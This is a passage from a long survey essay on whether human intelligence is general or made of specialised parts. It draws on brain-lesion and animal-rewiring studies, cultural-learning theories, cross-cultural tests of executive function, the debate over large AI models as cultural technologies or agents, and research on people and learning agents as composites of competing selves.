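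The two studies measured that involvement differently. Cipolotti and colleagues used the percentage of each lesion that fell within the network. A lesion of 5 cubic centimetres entirely inside the network scores 100%, while one of 60 cubic centimetres with 20 inside scores 33%, although it has destroyed four times as much of the network. Only 23 of the 176 patients with scans had no damage to the network, which left few people for comparison. When the researchers analysed the network's parts separately, damage to one part, in the right frontal lobe, did predict performance. The results cast doubt on whether all parts of the network matter equally, but they don't show that the network is unimportant.

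Studies that use other tests point to other brain areas. *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026) calculated *g* from 23 tests given to 473 patients and found that low scores were associated mainly with damage to the left hemisphere, especially where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet. *White matter disconnection of left multiple demand network* (Jiang, Bruss and colleagues, 2023) also links problems with mental control to the left hemisphere, while *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) links reasoning to the right. Researchers evidently do not yet agree on where the general part of human intelligence is, and "fluid intelligence", "*g*" and "control" may not refer to the same thing.

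Two of Sozer and colleagues' patients show why it is still useful to separate general from specific losses. Both scored poorly on tests of visual and spatial ability. One had right-hemisphere damage and an average *g*, so the loss was specific. The other had left-hemisphere damage and a low *g*, which explained the poor scores without any specific spatial loss. Across all the patients, the maps of damage linked to language, memory, speed and spatial ability overlapped less once the researchers removed the influence of *g*. Part of that result may come from the method, because their statistical model required the specific abilities to be uncorrelated.

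Tests of fluid intelligence also miss some of what people need in daily life. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that a loss of fluid intelligence predicts patients' difficulties on several standard laboratory tests of control, but not on a task closer to everyday life. Even if the multiple-demand network is as general as Duncan believes, it does not explain all of a person's ability to get things done.

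### Evolved modules or a universal learner

The specialised regions of an adult brain could be inherited, or they could form through learning, as the region for written words does. In his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell contrasts these two explanations. Under the evolved modularity hypothesis, which he associates with Cosmides and Tooby, genes specify much of the machinery for particular problems, and learning mostly adjusts it. Under the universal learning hypothesis, people are born with a way of learning, a system of rewards, a rough plan of the brain and a small library of simple circuits, and they learn all the other important mental programs.

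Cannell argues that the genome is too small to hold a detailed plan for a large brain. It can specify every connection in a brain of a thousand nerve cells, but in a large brain it has to build big areas by repeating simple patterns. The human primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, has about 200 million nerve cells, yet Cannell sees no reason to think its initial plan is more complicated than any other area's.

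He concedes that the same brain areas do the same jobs in almost everyone, which seems to favour evolved modules. But a universal learner could also produce this pattern if its inputs always arrived in the same places. The visual cortex might be visual simply because it receives signals from the eyes. To test this, researchers would have to send those signals to a different area.

### The rewired ferrets

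*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes experiments in which researchers diverted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, patches of their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as patches of visual cortex normally do.

The researchers then trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The animals could still recognise the lights after damage to the normal visual pathway, but not after the rewired auditory cortex was destroyed too. They were therefore using the auditory cortex to process signals from the eye.

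Cannell concluded that auditory cortex can become visual cortex just by receiving visual data. He also cited a device that lets blind people develop a primitive form of vision from signals on the tongue, and blind people who navigate by listening to the echoes of clicks, using mainly "visual" cortex. He considered the success of deep learning further, indirect evidence, because it showed that simple learning methods could produce complex abilities. This success makes universal learning more plausible but cannot show that the brain works this way.

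Makin and Krakauer draw a narrower conclusion from the ferrets. The behavioural test required the animals only to detect a light, so it did not show that they used the new responses to angled lines. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* adds that the ferrets' vision was worse than normal, although Cannell suggests that crude surgery might be to blame. Makin and Krakauer also note that the auditory and visual areas already have similar circuitry, so the ferrets' auditory cortex may have carried out its usual kind of processing on a new input.

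This explanation partly supports Cannell. If the first visual and auditory areas process whatever they receive in much the same way, their differences depend partly on input, as he claims. But both areas handle early sensory processing, so the experiment does not show that the cortex is equally flexible everywhere.

### The case against reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer argue that the brain never reorganises, even in infancy. By reorganisation they mean that a brain area receives a new kind of input, performs a new kind of computation on it, and so contributes to behaviour. They think learning strengthens or weakens what an area could already do.

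Some children who have a left-hemisphere stroke around birth develop normal language using the matching areas on the right. The left hemisphere usually dominates in language, but these right-hemisphere areas are also active during language in healthy people, to a lesser degree, so the reassignment is less dramatic than it looks. Many other children have lasting difficulties after such strokes, which would be surprising if any healthy tissue could take over.

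Researchers studied how deafness changes the brains of cats by cooling small areas to disable them temporarily. In three cats that had been deaf since infancy, cooling an area that normally helps locate sounds almost eliminated their ability to locate things by sight on one side. Cooling the same area in hearing cats did not affect their sight. Cooling part of the visual cortex left both deaf and hearing cats unable to locate things by sight. In the deaf cats, the auditory area had come to help with vision, but it kept its usual job of finding where things are and could not replace the visual cortex.

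Blind people's "visual" areas also seem to keep their usual functions. An area that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people when they recognise body parts by touch. In both groups, it responds more strongly when people feel moulds of hands than when they feel other objects. After sighted people learned to read Braille, their visual area for written words responded when they read with their fingers. When surgeons remove cataracts that have blinded children since birth, children as old as 12 can see something immediately, which suggests that other functions have not taken over their visual cortex.

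These findings are strong evidence against the idea that any area of cortex can learn to do anything. They are weaker evidence for inherited programs for particular subjects, because the ability to locate things or recognise shapes can serve many subjects. Makin and Krakauer's position is also hard to refute when an area does take on a new task, since they can say that it always had the capacity. A stronger test would be to predict in advance which new tasks an area could learn.

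### Growing up without seeing faces

Recognising faces is a good candidate for an inherited program, because faces have mattered to primates for millions of years. To test whether monkeys need experience to develop face regions in the brain, Michael Arcaro and his colleagues raised macaques that never saw a face. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, their caretakers wore masks but left their hands and bodies visible. Dividers hid the other monkeys in the room, though the infants could hear and smell them.

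After a year, the monkeys had no face regions, but they had regions for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places. A general failure of vision therefore didn't cause the lack of face regions. When the monkeys later saw faces, their responses in these regions never became as strong as in other monkeys, perhaps because an early period for learning had passed.

Normally raised monkeys do not have face regions at birth either. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* followed four infants that grew up with their mothers. Researchers scanned two of them many times between the ages of ten days and more than two years, as the regions emerged. This gradual emergence alone could reflect maturation or learning, but the deprived monkeys show that seeing faces is necessary for the regions to develop.

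This is compatible with the evidence from blind people, who have a region for bodies without ever having seen one. They have felt hands and bodies all their lives, so their responses show that a region can develop without sight, but not that it can develop without learning. The monkeys' results do not rule out an inherited contribution. Genes may determine where a face region can form, or make infants look at faces, even if the region needs experience to develop.

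### Face recognition in an artificial network

Researchers can fully control an artificial network's starting point and experience. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained AlexNet, a program for classifying images, after removing every picture that contained a face. The network was not significantly worse than a normally trained one at categorising faces or telling them apart, and parts of it still responded selectively to faces, although less specifically.

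AlexNet had no evolutionary history of recognising faces and, in this experiment, no experience of them, so its selective responses must have come from its design and from what it had learned about other things. Features useful for recognising animals or household objects may also distinguish faces. If an infant or animal responded to faces without any experience of them, that would therefore not prove it had an innate program for them.

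The network and the monkeys gave opposite results, which shows that AlexNet is not an accurate model of how a macaque's visual system develops. AlexNet was trained on labelled photographs, whereas the monkeys learned from a year of looking around a room. Training a network can show that a certain combination of design and experience is enough to produce specialisation, but not that the brain uses the same combination.

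### Learning and steering

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a small, mostly innate part that steers it. The learning part includes the cortex, and the steering part includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, which control drives such as hunger, as well as many reflexes. A part that learns from scratch can still have innate structure, because genes can determine how it is connected and how it learns. The steering part might, for instance, make a baby look towards faces and find company rewarding, while the cortex learns to tell one person from another.

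Byrnes's division resembles the position, discussed earlier, that people inherit specialised motivations but rely on general mechanisms to work out how to satisfy them. It is consistent with the findings on face-deprived monkeys, because a cortex that learns from scratch cannot learn about faces if the monkey never sees any. But it does not imply that the adult mind is general-purpose, since the cortex could learn programs as specialised as the one for reading.

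Makin and Krakauer would probably object that the cortex is too constrained from the start to be described as learning from scratch. They ask what would have happened if the ferrets' visual signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, whose circuitry is unlike that of the sensory areas. If cells there also came to respond to lines at particular angles, the case for a common way of learning throughout the cortex would be much stronger.

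## Children, other apes and people of different cultures

To partly separate what people inherit from what they learn, researchers can test children before they start school, give the same tests to other apes, and compare people who grew up in different cultures.

### Toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The tests took five hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. Some concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward as its hiding place moved, or choosing the larger of two amounts. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching.

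Children and chimpanzees each succeeded on about 68% of the physical trials, and orangutans on about 59%. Children succeeded on about 74% of the social trials, and both kinds of ape on only about a third. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes a task in which an experimenter showed how to get a prize out of a tube. The children copied the method, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

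Herrmann and colleagues proposed the cultural intelligence hypothesis, that humans evolved special social skills for learning from others and sharing knowledge with them. Children would then use those skills to learn about the physical world, and so overtake other apes in understanding it too. If people differed from other apes mainly in having more general intelligence, the children should already have done better on both kinds of test.

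However, the primatologist Frans de Waal and his colleagues objected that the experimenters were human, so the apes had to learn from another species while the children did not. The children had also spent more than two years with people who talked, pointed and demonstrated things to them, so their advantage might be partly learned.

The tie on the physical tests is hard to interpret. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons performed about as well as apes overall. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If the tests barely distinguish a baboon from a chimpanzee, they might also miss a general advantage that children have over chimpanzees.

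A talent for social learning could also make a species better at solving problems alone. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans living in similar conditions in zoos. The Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better. Forss and colleagues suggest that where animals have more chances to learn from each other, natural selection also improves individual learning. On this version of the hypothesis, culture favours broader intelligence, not only a specialised social skill.

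### Knowledge that no individual worked out

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains human success by cumulative culture, in which each generation learns skills from the last and adds small improvements. One of his examples in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) is bitter cassava, which contains substances that release cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solid part for two days before baking it. Boiling the roots is enough to remove the bitter taste, but the remaining cyanide can cause illness years later. Someone who dropped the apparently pointless steps would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong, so copying the whole procedure is safer than reasoning about it.

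In 2004 Henrich published a model of how such skills accumulate. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or insight. The average skill then changes by

Δz = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

Here z is the average level of skill, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much the copies vary. When α is five times β, the average skill improves only if there are more than about 83 learners. When α is seven times β, it improves only if there are more than about 616. A small group can therefore lose a complicated skill even if its members are as clever as those of a larger group.

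Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, where people had a simpler set of tools than mainland Australians after rising seas separated the two groups. Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and their colleagues argued in 2016 that neither the Tasmanian case nor other archaeological evidence shows that population size controls cultural complexity. The cassava example doesn't depend on the model, because it shows only that people can use a solution they don't understand.

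Henrich's theory still depends on evolved tendencies in each learner to copy people who are successful, respected or older. These tendencies are specialised for learning from others, but they apply to cooking as readily as to toolmaking.

### Heyes's cognitive gadgets

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people acquire ways of thinking, as well as knowledge, from their culture. On her account, what human genes provide is fairly modest. Infants are unusually sociable and attentive to faces and voices, and they have more powerful versions of processes other animals share, such as associative learning and memory. Cultural learning then builds more specialised mechanisms, including imitation, language and mind-reading (the ability to work out what others think).

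Imitation looks like a good candidate for an inherited program, because a baby who copies a frown has to match a face she can see to movements she can only feel. Heyes argues that babies learn the connection between the two, for instance when adults imitate them. In one experiment, she and her colleagues trained people to move their little finger when they saw an index finger move, and the reverse. Watching a finger move usually prepares the muscle that moves the same finger, but after the training it prepared the muscle for the other finger. So experience can change the connection, though its starting point could still be inherited.

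Imitation by newborns would be stronger evidence for such a starting point. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that very young babies copy facial gestures such as sticking out the tongue. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and her colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly during their first nine weeks and found no evidence of imitation. Meltzoff and others have criticised the newer study's methods.

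Heyes's evidence on mind-reading includes research in Nicaragua, where deaf children created a new sign language after schools first brought them together in the late 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that the first generation of signers had few signs for thoughts and beliefs. As adults, they were worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. Two years later, the older signers used more of these signs and made better predictions. This suggests that people need language or conversation to develop mind-reading fully, but that could be true even if the ability is inherited.

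Alexandra Roige and Peter Carruthers make a similar objection to the whole theory. They argue that Heyes contrasts gadgets with fully formed instincts, whereas most scientists who believe in innate mechanisms think people inherit specialised ways of learning. Someone could inherit a system for learning about other minds and still need years of experience to use it well.

Critics also cite experiments in which infants under two seemed to expect people to act on false beliefs, although several attempts to repeat such findings have failed. Another objection is that if children in every generation benefited from learning the same gadget, natural selection should have favoured genes that made it easier to learn. Heyes replies that gadgets need to change faster than genes can evolve. This is plausible for writing, but less so for mind-reading, since our ancestors probably had to understand one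 another for hundreds of thousands of years.

### What literacy changes

Reading avoids most of these objections because it is too recent for a dedicated program to have evolved. When children learn to read, they adapt to letters a part of the visual system that already recognises shapes such as the corners where edges meet. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls this process neuronal recycling, and it produces the visual word form area. Scripts also suit the brain because their inventors chose shapes that people find easy to recognise.

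In 2010 Dehaene and his colleagues published brain scans of 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults, and 31 had learned as children. In better readers, the left visual cortex responded more strongly to written words, and an area that processes speech sounds responded more strongly to speech. Even those who had learned as adults showed many of these changes. The area that responds to written words responded slightly less to faces in readers, which suggests that words and faces compete for the same tissue.

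Learning an alphabet also changes what people can do with speech. In a 1979 study by José Morais and his colleagues, Portuguese adults who had never learned to read found it very hard to remove the first sound from a spoken non-word, while people from similar backgrounds who had learned as adults could usually do it. Literacy therefore gives people a specialised skill they can use outside reading and writing, though still within language.

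### Executive functions with and without school

Schooling may also shape abilities that seem general, such as the executive processes (or executive functions) that Kovacs and Conway use to explain why mental test scores correlate. Psychologists have usually assumed that standard tests of these processes measure something universal, but they have mostly tested people in industrial societies with schools for everyone.

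Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, gave five such tests to children from four groups. Two groups came from related peoples in the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola. Another group, Tsimane children in Bolivia, went to school but typically shared no language with their teachers.

In one test, children sorted cards by one feature, such as colour, and then had to switch to another, such as shape. The last column of the table shows how many children over ten kept sorting by the first feature.

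| Group | Schooling | Children | Average age | Did not switch, over age 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | High-quality | 76 | 7.7 | None |
| Kunene, at school | High-quality | 70 | 11.7 | 1 of 41 |
| Tsimane | Limited | 73 | 10.6 | 6 of 31 |
| Kunene, not at school | None | 64 | 9.7 | 7 of 20 |

Almost all British children over five switched. The British children were the youngest on average, but when children had to repeat a list of unrelated words, 27 of the 76 British children remembered more than four, compared with 7 of the 207 others. Most of the Tsimane and unschooled Kunene children never repeated even two words in reverse order, despite examples and up to four explanations.

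These children are very unlikely to have had poor control of their behaviour in general. As Kroupin and colleagues point out, ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings, which is much harder than anything we ask of British five-year-olds. They imagine a psychologist from the Himba, one of the Kunene peoples, who regards herding as a basic test of attention and finds children in Boston completely inept at guiding goats across a day's pasture. School and the tests both require children to follow arbitrary rules about things that have no practical purpose at the time.

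The children may have differed for reasons other than school. Nobody assigned Kunene children to attend school or stay at home, so the families of schooled and unschooled children may have differed in other ways. British children also named far more animals and other items than schooled Kunene children, perhaps because they knew more words. But at least 90% of each group passed checks that they understood the card-sorting task, so the main difference there was probably in how readily they switched.

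*Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts* (Niebaum, 2026) reanalysed the data. Older children did better on most of the tests, even in the group that had never attended school. Among children at school, those with higher test scores tended to be better at reading and mathematics, and many of these correlations remained after controlling for years of schooling. Niebaum concluded that the tests measure something both universal and culturally specific.

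In *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum* (2026), Kroupin, Davis and colleagues accept that executive functions can be both. But they point out that mathematics and card sorting both involve manipulating arbitrary rules, so a culturally specific skill could explain the correlation between them. Such a skill could not so easily explain why unschooled children improve with age. To find out whether the tests measure general control, researchers would need to check whether scores also predict success at something unlike school, such as herding. Kroupin and colleagues know of no study that has related scores on these tests to how people fare in societies without schools.

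Mazzaferro and colleagues argue that Western tests are not valid elsewhere, and that psychologists should measure control in circumstances that suit each culture. Kroupin and colleagues reply that familiar tasks would miss part of what matters. A Himba child about to start school will need to cope with its unfamiliar demands, however well she handles cattle.

These results make it harder to classify executive functions as evolved and general-purpose. Some of their mechanisms may be inherited and work on any subject, while school teaches people to apply them to arbitrary problems. That would also help explain why education raises scores on varied tests, even though brief mental exercises do not improve performance on tasks unlike those practised.

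### Apprenticeship and the stages of life

In *The Evolved Apprentice* (2012), the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that long before there were schools, people learned difficult skills mainly by practising in surroundings that adults had organised to help them. A child who wants to make stone tools can watch an expert, handle unfinished pieces, try an easy step and get advice when it goes wrong. The child can then learn the skill without rediscovering everything alone, even if the expert doesn't put everything into words.

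Sterelny uses this to explain how people could acquire complex skills without an evolved program for each one. He argues that human environments changed too quickly for inherited information to be reliable, but adults could pass on up-to-date skills. Better skills produced more food, which supported a longer childhood and more time to learn. His account offers a cultural answer to Tooby and Cosmides's problem of combinatorial explosion, because the learner's surroundings rule out most of the useless options.

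The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks apprenticeship suits school-age children, but younger children need to explore. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), she recalls her two-year-old son trying to eat an avocado with a spoon. He banged it and turned it over instead of concentrating on getting it into his mouth, which made him a poor eater but perhaps a good experimenter. She compares this to a method in computer science that tries very different solutions at first and later makes smaller and smaller adjustments.

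An experiment published in 2014 by Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and their colleagues shows how exploring can be an advantage. Four-year-olds and adults saw a machine that lit up only when two particular objects were on it together. The children were more likely than the adults to apply this unusual rule to new objects. The adults tended to assume that one object was enough, which is usually a sensible guess about machines but was wrong here.

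Gopnik concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only abilities in tension with one another. Being open to unlikely ideas makes it harder to concentrate on a known goal, so no mind can be best at both. She sees childhood as a time mainly for exploring and adulthood for using what we know. In old age, people can care for the young and pass on what they have learned.

Test scores can correlate positively even if these abilities trade off against each other, because the tests mostly measure how well people reach goals that someone else has set. Gopnik's interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, objected that openness, a personality trait, also correlates positively with IQ. Gopnik replied that such traits are misleading summaries too. Even if she is right that intelligence is not a single quantity, people may still have a few general abilities. Exploration, for example, is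 not specialised by subject, since a child can explore spoons, plants and other people's reactions.

### A person alone or a person in a society

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers had learned from the Yandruwandha to eat nardoo, a fern, but seem to have skipped steps that make it safe. Henrich uses the story to show that intelligence helps people little if they lack the right cultural knowledge. The range of environments humans live in is therefore poor evidence of what one person could manage alone.

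Many modern achievements also depend on institutions. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) draws on Herbert Simon's view that people build institutions because each person can understand so little of the world. A baker, for example, can learn from the price of wheat that it is scarce without knowing about the drought or war that caused the shortage. Farrell and Shalizi call humanity's ability to use its accumulated knowledge in this way "anthology intelligence", a phrase from the economist Brad DeLong.

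Individual humans, as well as societies, are general. A human baby can grow up in almost any society and learn its language and skills. Exposure to human culture is not enough to produce this capacity, since chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn to talk fluently or run a business. Although individuals have this capacity to learn, the range of things that humans can already do belongs mostly to groups. On the extended-mind view, even an individual's abilities include those that depend on a notebook or a tool.

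A person tested without books, colleagues or time to learn will achieve much less than people usually do. But comparing an AI system with everything that humanity has done sets a standard that no person meets.

### Large models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is, in effect, getting help from thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues argue that people misunderstand large models when they regard them primarily as intelligent agents. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass between people, as printing did.

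Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents can perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence arrives, and design new goals. They accept that an artificial system could do this in principle, but in 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from human abilities. In their view, large models only sample and generate text and images, without any conception of truth, and making them bigger will not turn them into agents.

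Cowen raised the strongest objection to Gopnik when he said that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, could solve economics problems he had just invented. She replied that the models had found patterns of reasoning in human writing and were applying them to new cases. She asked whether Cowen or the Berkeley library knew more, to show that holding a lot of information differs from being intelligent.

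The comparison with a library is less convincing if models learn ways of reasoning, because a library cannot use the methods in its books. Heyes thinks humans acquire their cognitive gadgets by learning to reason from other people, and children do much of this learning at school. Since people get so many of their abilities from culture, the fact that a model does too doesn't show that it lacks intelligence. Gopnik's better point is that even very young children also learn by experimenting on the world.

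AI agents have since become a more direct test of the thesis. In February 2026, Salvaggio's *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* described the "agentic turn" as a harder challenge for critics of language models, because developers now sell systems that write software and carry out many steps across different applications. An agent that has to find out why a program crashes, for example, can guess the cause, change one line, run the program and drop the guess if it still crashes. The result of that run was not in the model's training data, so the agent has used new evidence to revise its view.

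Such an agent meets some of Farrell and colleagues' conditions within software, because it acts on its surroundings and learns from the results, at least during the task. It meets the others less clearly. People usually choose its main goal, even if it sets smaller ones itself, and finding a bug falls far short of building a new scientific theory. Gopnik also stressed that a two-year-old experiments with physical objects, which is much harder for AI than working with text.

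Farrell and Shalizi held to their position in 2026, calling it a "category error" to see large models as developing into self-motivated agents. They report that language models' reasoning tends to become less coherent the longer it continues, which would make it hard for the models to pursue a goal consistently. They also doubt that agents can replace a bureaucracy, because officials at every level have to keep weighing aims that cannot be measured on one scale. Officials running a public works programme, for instance, may have to choose between helping the unemployed immediately and stimulating the economy.

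These are good reasons to doubt that current agents can do everything an institution does, but the systems could still be agents in the ordinary sense, which requires only that they act in pursuit of goals. A social technology can also be an agent. A central bank, for example, is an institution that raises interest rates to reduce inflation. Likewise, a large model can be a way of using other people's knowledge and also, with software that lets it act, part of an agent.

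## Whether a person acts as a single agent

A central bank can act as one agent even when its officials disagree. People also have conflicting aims, so we can ask how far a person acts as a single agent. This is a separate question from how many things the person can do, because a system can have unified goals or broad abilities without having both. A chess program pursues one goal and can do almost nothing else, while a coalition government can run schools, hospitals and an army even when its ministries work against each other.

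In the *Republic*, Plato argued that a thirsty man who refuses to drink must have at least two parts, because one thing cannot both want and reject the same drink at the same time. *You are both one self and many selves*, an article from the Institute of Art and Ideas, asks whether such conflict shows that we are more than one agent. Conflict alone doesn't show this, since the wind can push a single boat one way while the current pushes it another. We also need to know whether the conflicting parts have their own goals and ways of pursuing them.

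### The society of mind

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky described a mind made of many small processes, none of them intelligent on its own. When a child plays with blocks, for example, a process called Builder relies on simpler ones that find a block, grasp it and put it on a tower. Another process, Wrecker, makes the child knock the tower down. Both are part of a larger process for playing with blocks, which competes with the processes that make the child eat and sleep.

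Minsky proposed that when two processes stay in conflict, the larger process they belong to weakens against its rivals. For example, if building and wrecking remain deadlocked within a child's play, the child stops playing and looks for food, without a central self having to judge the conflict. This is an idea about how a mind could work, not an experimental finding, but it extends the composite view from abilities to motives.

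### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie divided the person by time instead. In *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he argued that people value a reward roughly according to a hyperbola:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is the present value of the reward, A is its amount, D is the delay before it arrives, and k is how steeply the person discounts delay. Suppose a very impatient person, with a k of 1 per day, can have either £30 on a certain day or £100 three days later.

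| Time of decision | Value of £30 | Value of £100 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the £30 | 30/11 = £2.73 | 100/14 = £7.14 | £100 |
| One day before | 30/2 = £15 | 100/5 = £20 | £100 |
| On the day | 30/1 = £30 | 100/4 = £25 | £30 |

The preference reverses about seven hours before the £30 is available, although the amounts and the time between them stay the same. This would not happen if each day of delay reduced a reward's value by the same percentage, because the ratio between the two rewards' values would then be the same however far away they were.

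Ainslie concluded that a person resembles a series of selves who have to bargain with each other. Today's self can bind tomorrow's, for instance by giving the money to a friend to look after. It can also treat each choice as a precedent. Suppose the same offer will be repeated twice, at ten-day intervals, and the person expects to choose each time as she does today. Always taking the £30 is now worth 30 + 2.73 + 1.43, or about £34, while always waiting is worth 25 + 7.14 + 4.17, or about £36. She therefore waits, even though her discounting hasn't changed. The bargain can still fail, because she may decide that today is an exception.

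Restricting one's own later choices doesn't require much reflection. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, a few pigeons learned to peck a key whose only effect was to remove a later temptation.

### Planning and habit

People can also use more than one method to pursue the same goal. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which planning and habit lead to different choices. Seventeen people each did 201 trials, starting each one by choosing between two symbols. One symbol led to screen A 70% of the time and screen B 30% of the time, and the other had the opposite odds. Each screen offered another choice, which might win a small amount of money. The chances of winning changed slowly, so people had to keep learning.

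Suppose symbol A usually leads to a pink screen and symbol B to a blue one. Someone chooses A but this time gets the blue screen and wins a reward. A habit learner, which repeats whatever came before a reward, will be more likely to choose A again. A planner will switch to B, because the blue screen now looks better and B is more likely to lead to it.

The choices showed both patterns. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% for habit and 39% for planning, though this varied a good deal between people. Brain scans didn't show two neatly separate systems. A signal in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, reflected both methods, though the researchers had expected it to reflect habit alone. It reflected planning more strongly in people who planned more.

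The percentages depend on the task. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original version of the task gave people little incentive to plan. According to *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, changing the task's structure can also alter the pattern of choices each method predicts. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported that people relied mainly on planning when they were given fuller instructions.

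This experiment is better evidence that people combine methods than that they have competing goals, since participants used both methods to try to win money. Habit and planning conflict more seriously when circumstances change. For example, someone who has moved house may set off for the old address after work. We would normally call this a mistake by one agent, not a success for another agent that wanted to go there.

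### Split-brain patients

Surgeons have treated some cases of severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. From the early 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues tested people who had had this operation. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. The left hemisphere usually produces speech. When the experimenters briefly showed a word on the left, so that only the right hemisphere received it, patients typically said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick out the object it named with their left hand.

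Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. From a set of pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the chicken went with the claw and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The image of the snow had not reached the hemisphere that produced this explanation. Gazzaniga inferred that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes up a coherent story about actions without information about their causes.

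Sperry took such results to mean that each hemisphere had its own mind. Yair Pinto and his colleagues challenged this in 2017, after testing two patients. Both could report whether and where something had appeared on either side of the visual field, and they did so almost equally well with the left hand, the right hand or speech. But they could not compare two pictures on opposite sides. The team concluded that the operation had divided perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

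Gazzaniga and others replied that the hemispheres might still have been exchanging information. One hemisphere can cue the other by moving the eyes or head, each has some control over the hand on its own side, and connections deeper in the brain survive the operation. These routes might carry simple information, such as an object's location, but not enough detail to compare two pictures. Tests on two patients can't rule out such an exchange.

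The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that a split-brain patient has two minds, each able to act intentionally, but is still one person. The number of minds could matter ethically if moral status depends partly on agency. Split-brain patients usually behave much like anyone else. Their hands occasionally conflict, mostly soon after surgery. But two hemispheres that share a body can't walk in different directions, and they see the results of each other's actions. Some of the unity that we attribute to a person's mind may therefore come from having one body.

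### A simulation of multiple selves

If people have several competing motives, this need not be a defect. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared two designs for a simulated creature that had to satisfy four needs, such as food and water. It lived on a grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner, and could sense only the nearby squares and its four internal levels, which fell slightly with every step. Each level started at 0.5, and the creature had to raise them all to about 5 and keep them there.

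In one design, a single learner received a reward for reducing a combined measure of all the shortfalls. In the other, four learners each received a reward for one need only. Each learner scored the four possible moves, and the creature made the move with the highest total. For instance, if the food learner gave north 5 and east 3, and the water learner gave north 0 and east 4, the creature went east. The two designs had about the same number of adjustable parameters.

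The single learner needed a long period of random movement at the start to find where things were. The four learners did at least as well with almost no random movement, because whenever the creature went somewhere new to meet one need, the learners for the other three needs also learned what was there.

Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, which the creature had never experienced. The four learners kept the remaining needs under control, but the single learner did not clearly recover. The way it combined the needs may explain part of this failure. Its overall drive was

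D = √(Σ |target − level|⁴)

and its reward was the reduction in D. With one level stuck 15 units from its target, the sum always includes 15⁴, or 50,625. If another level is one unit below its target, restoring it changes D by only about 0.002, compared with 1 if every other need is satisfied. The single learner thus received hardly any reward for looking after its other needs. A different formula might have made it less fragile.

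The full version of the research, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested agents in a variety of environments. The divided agents again explored without special encouragement and coped better with change, and they kept their advantage as the number of needs increased. The paper suggests that these benefits may be why people have so often described themselves as having multiple selves.

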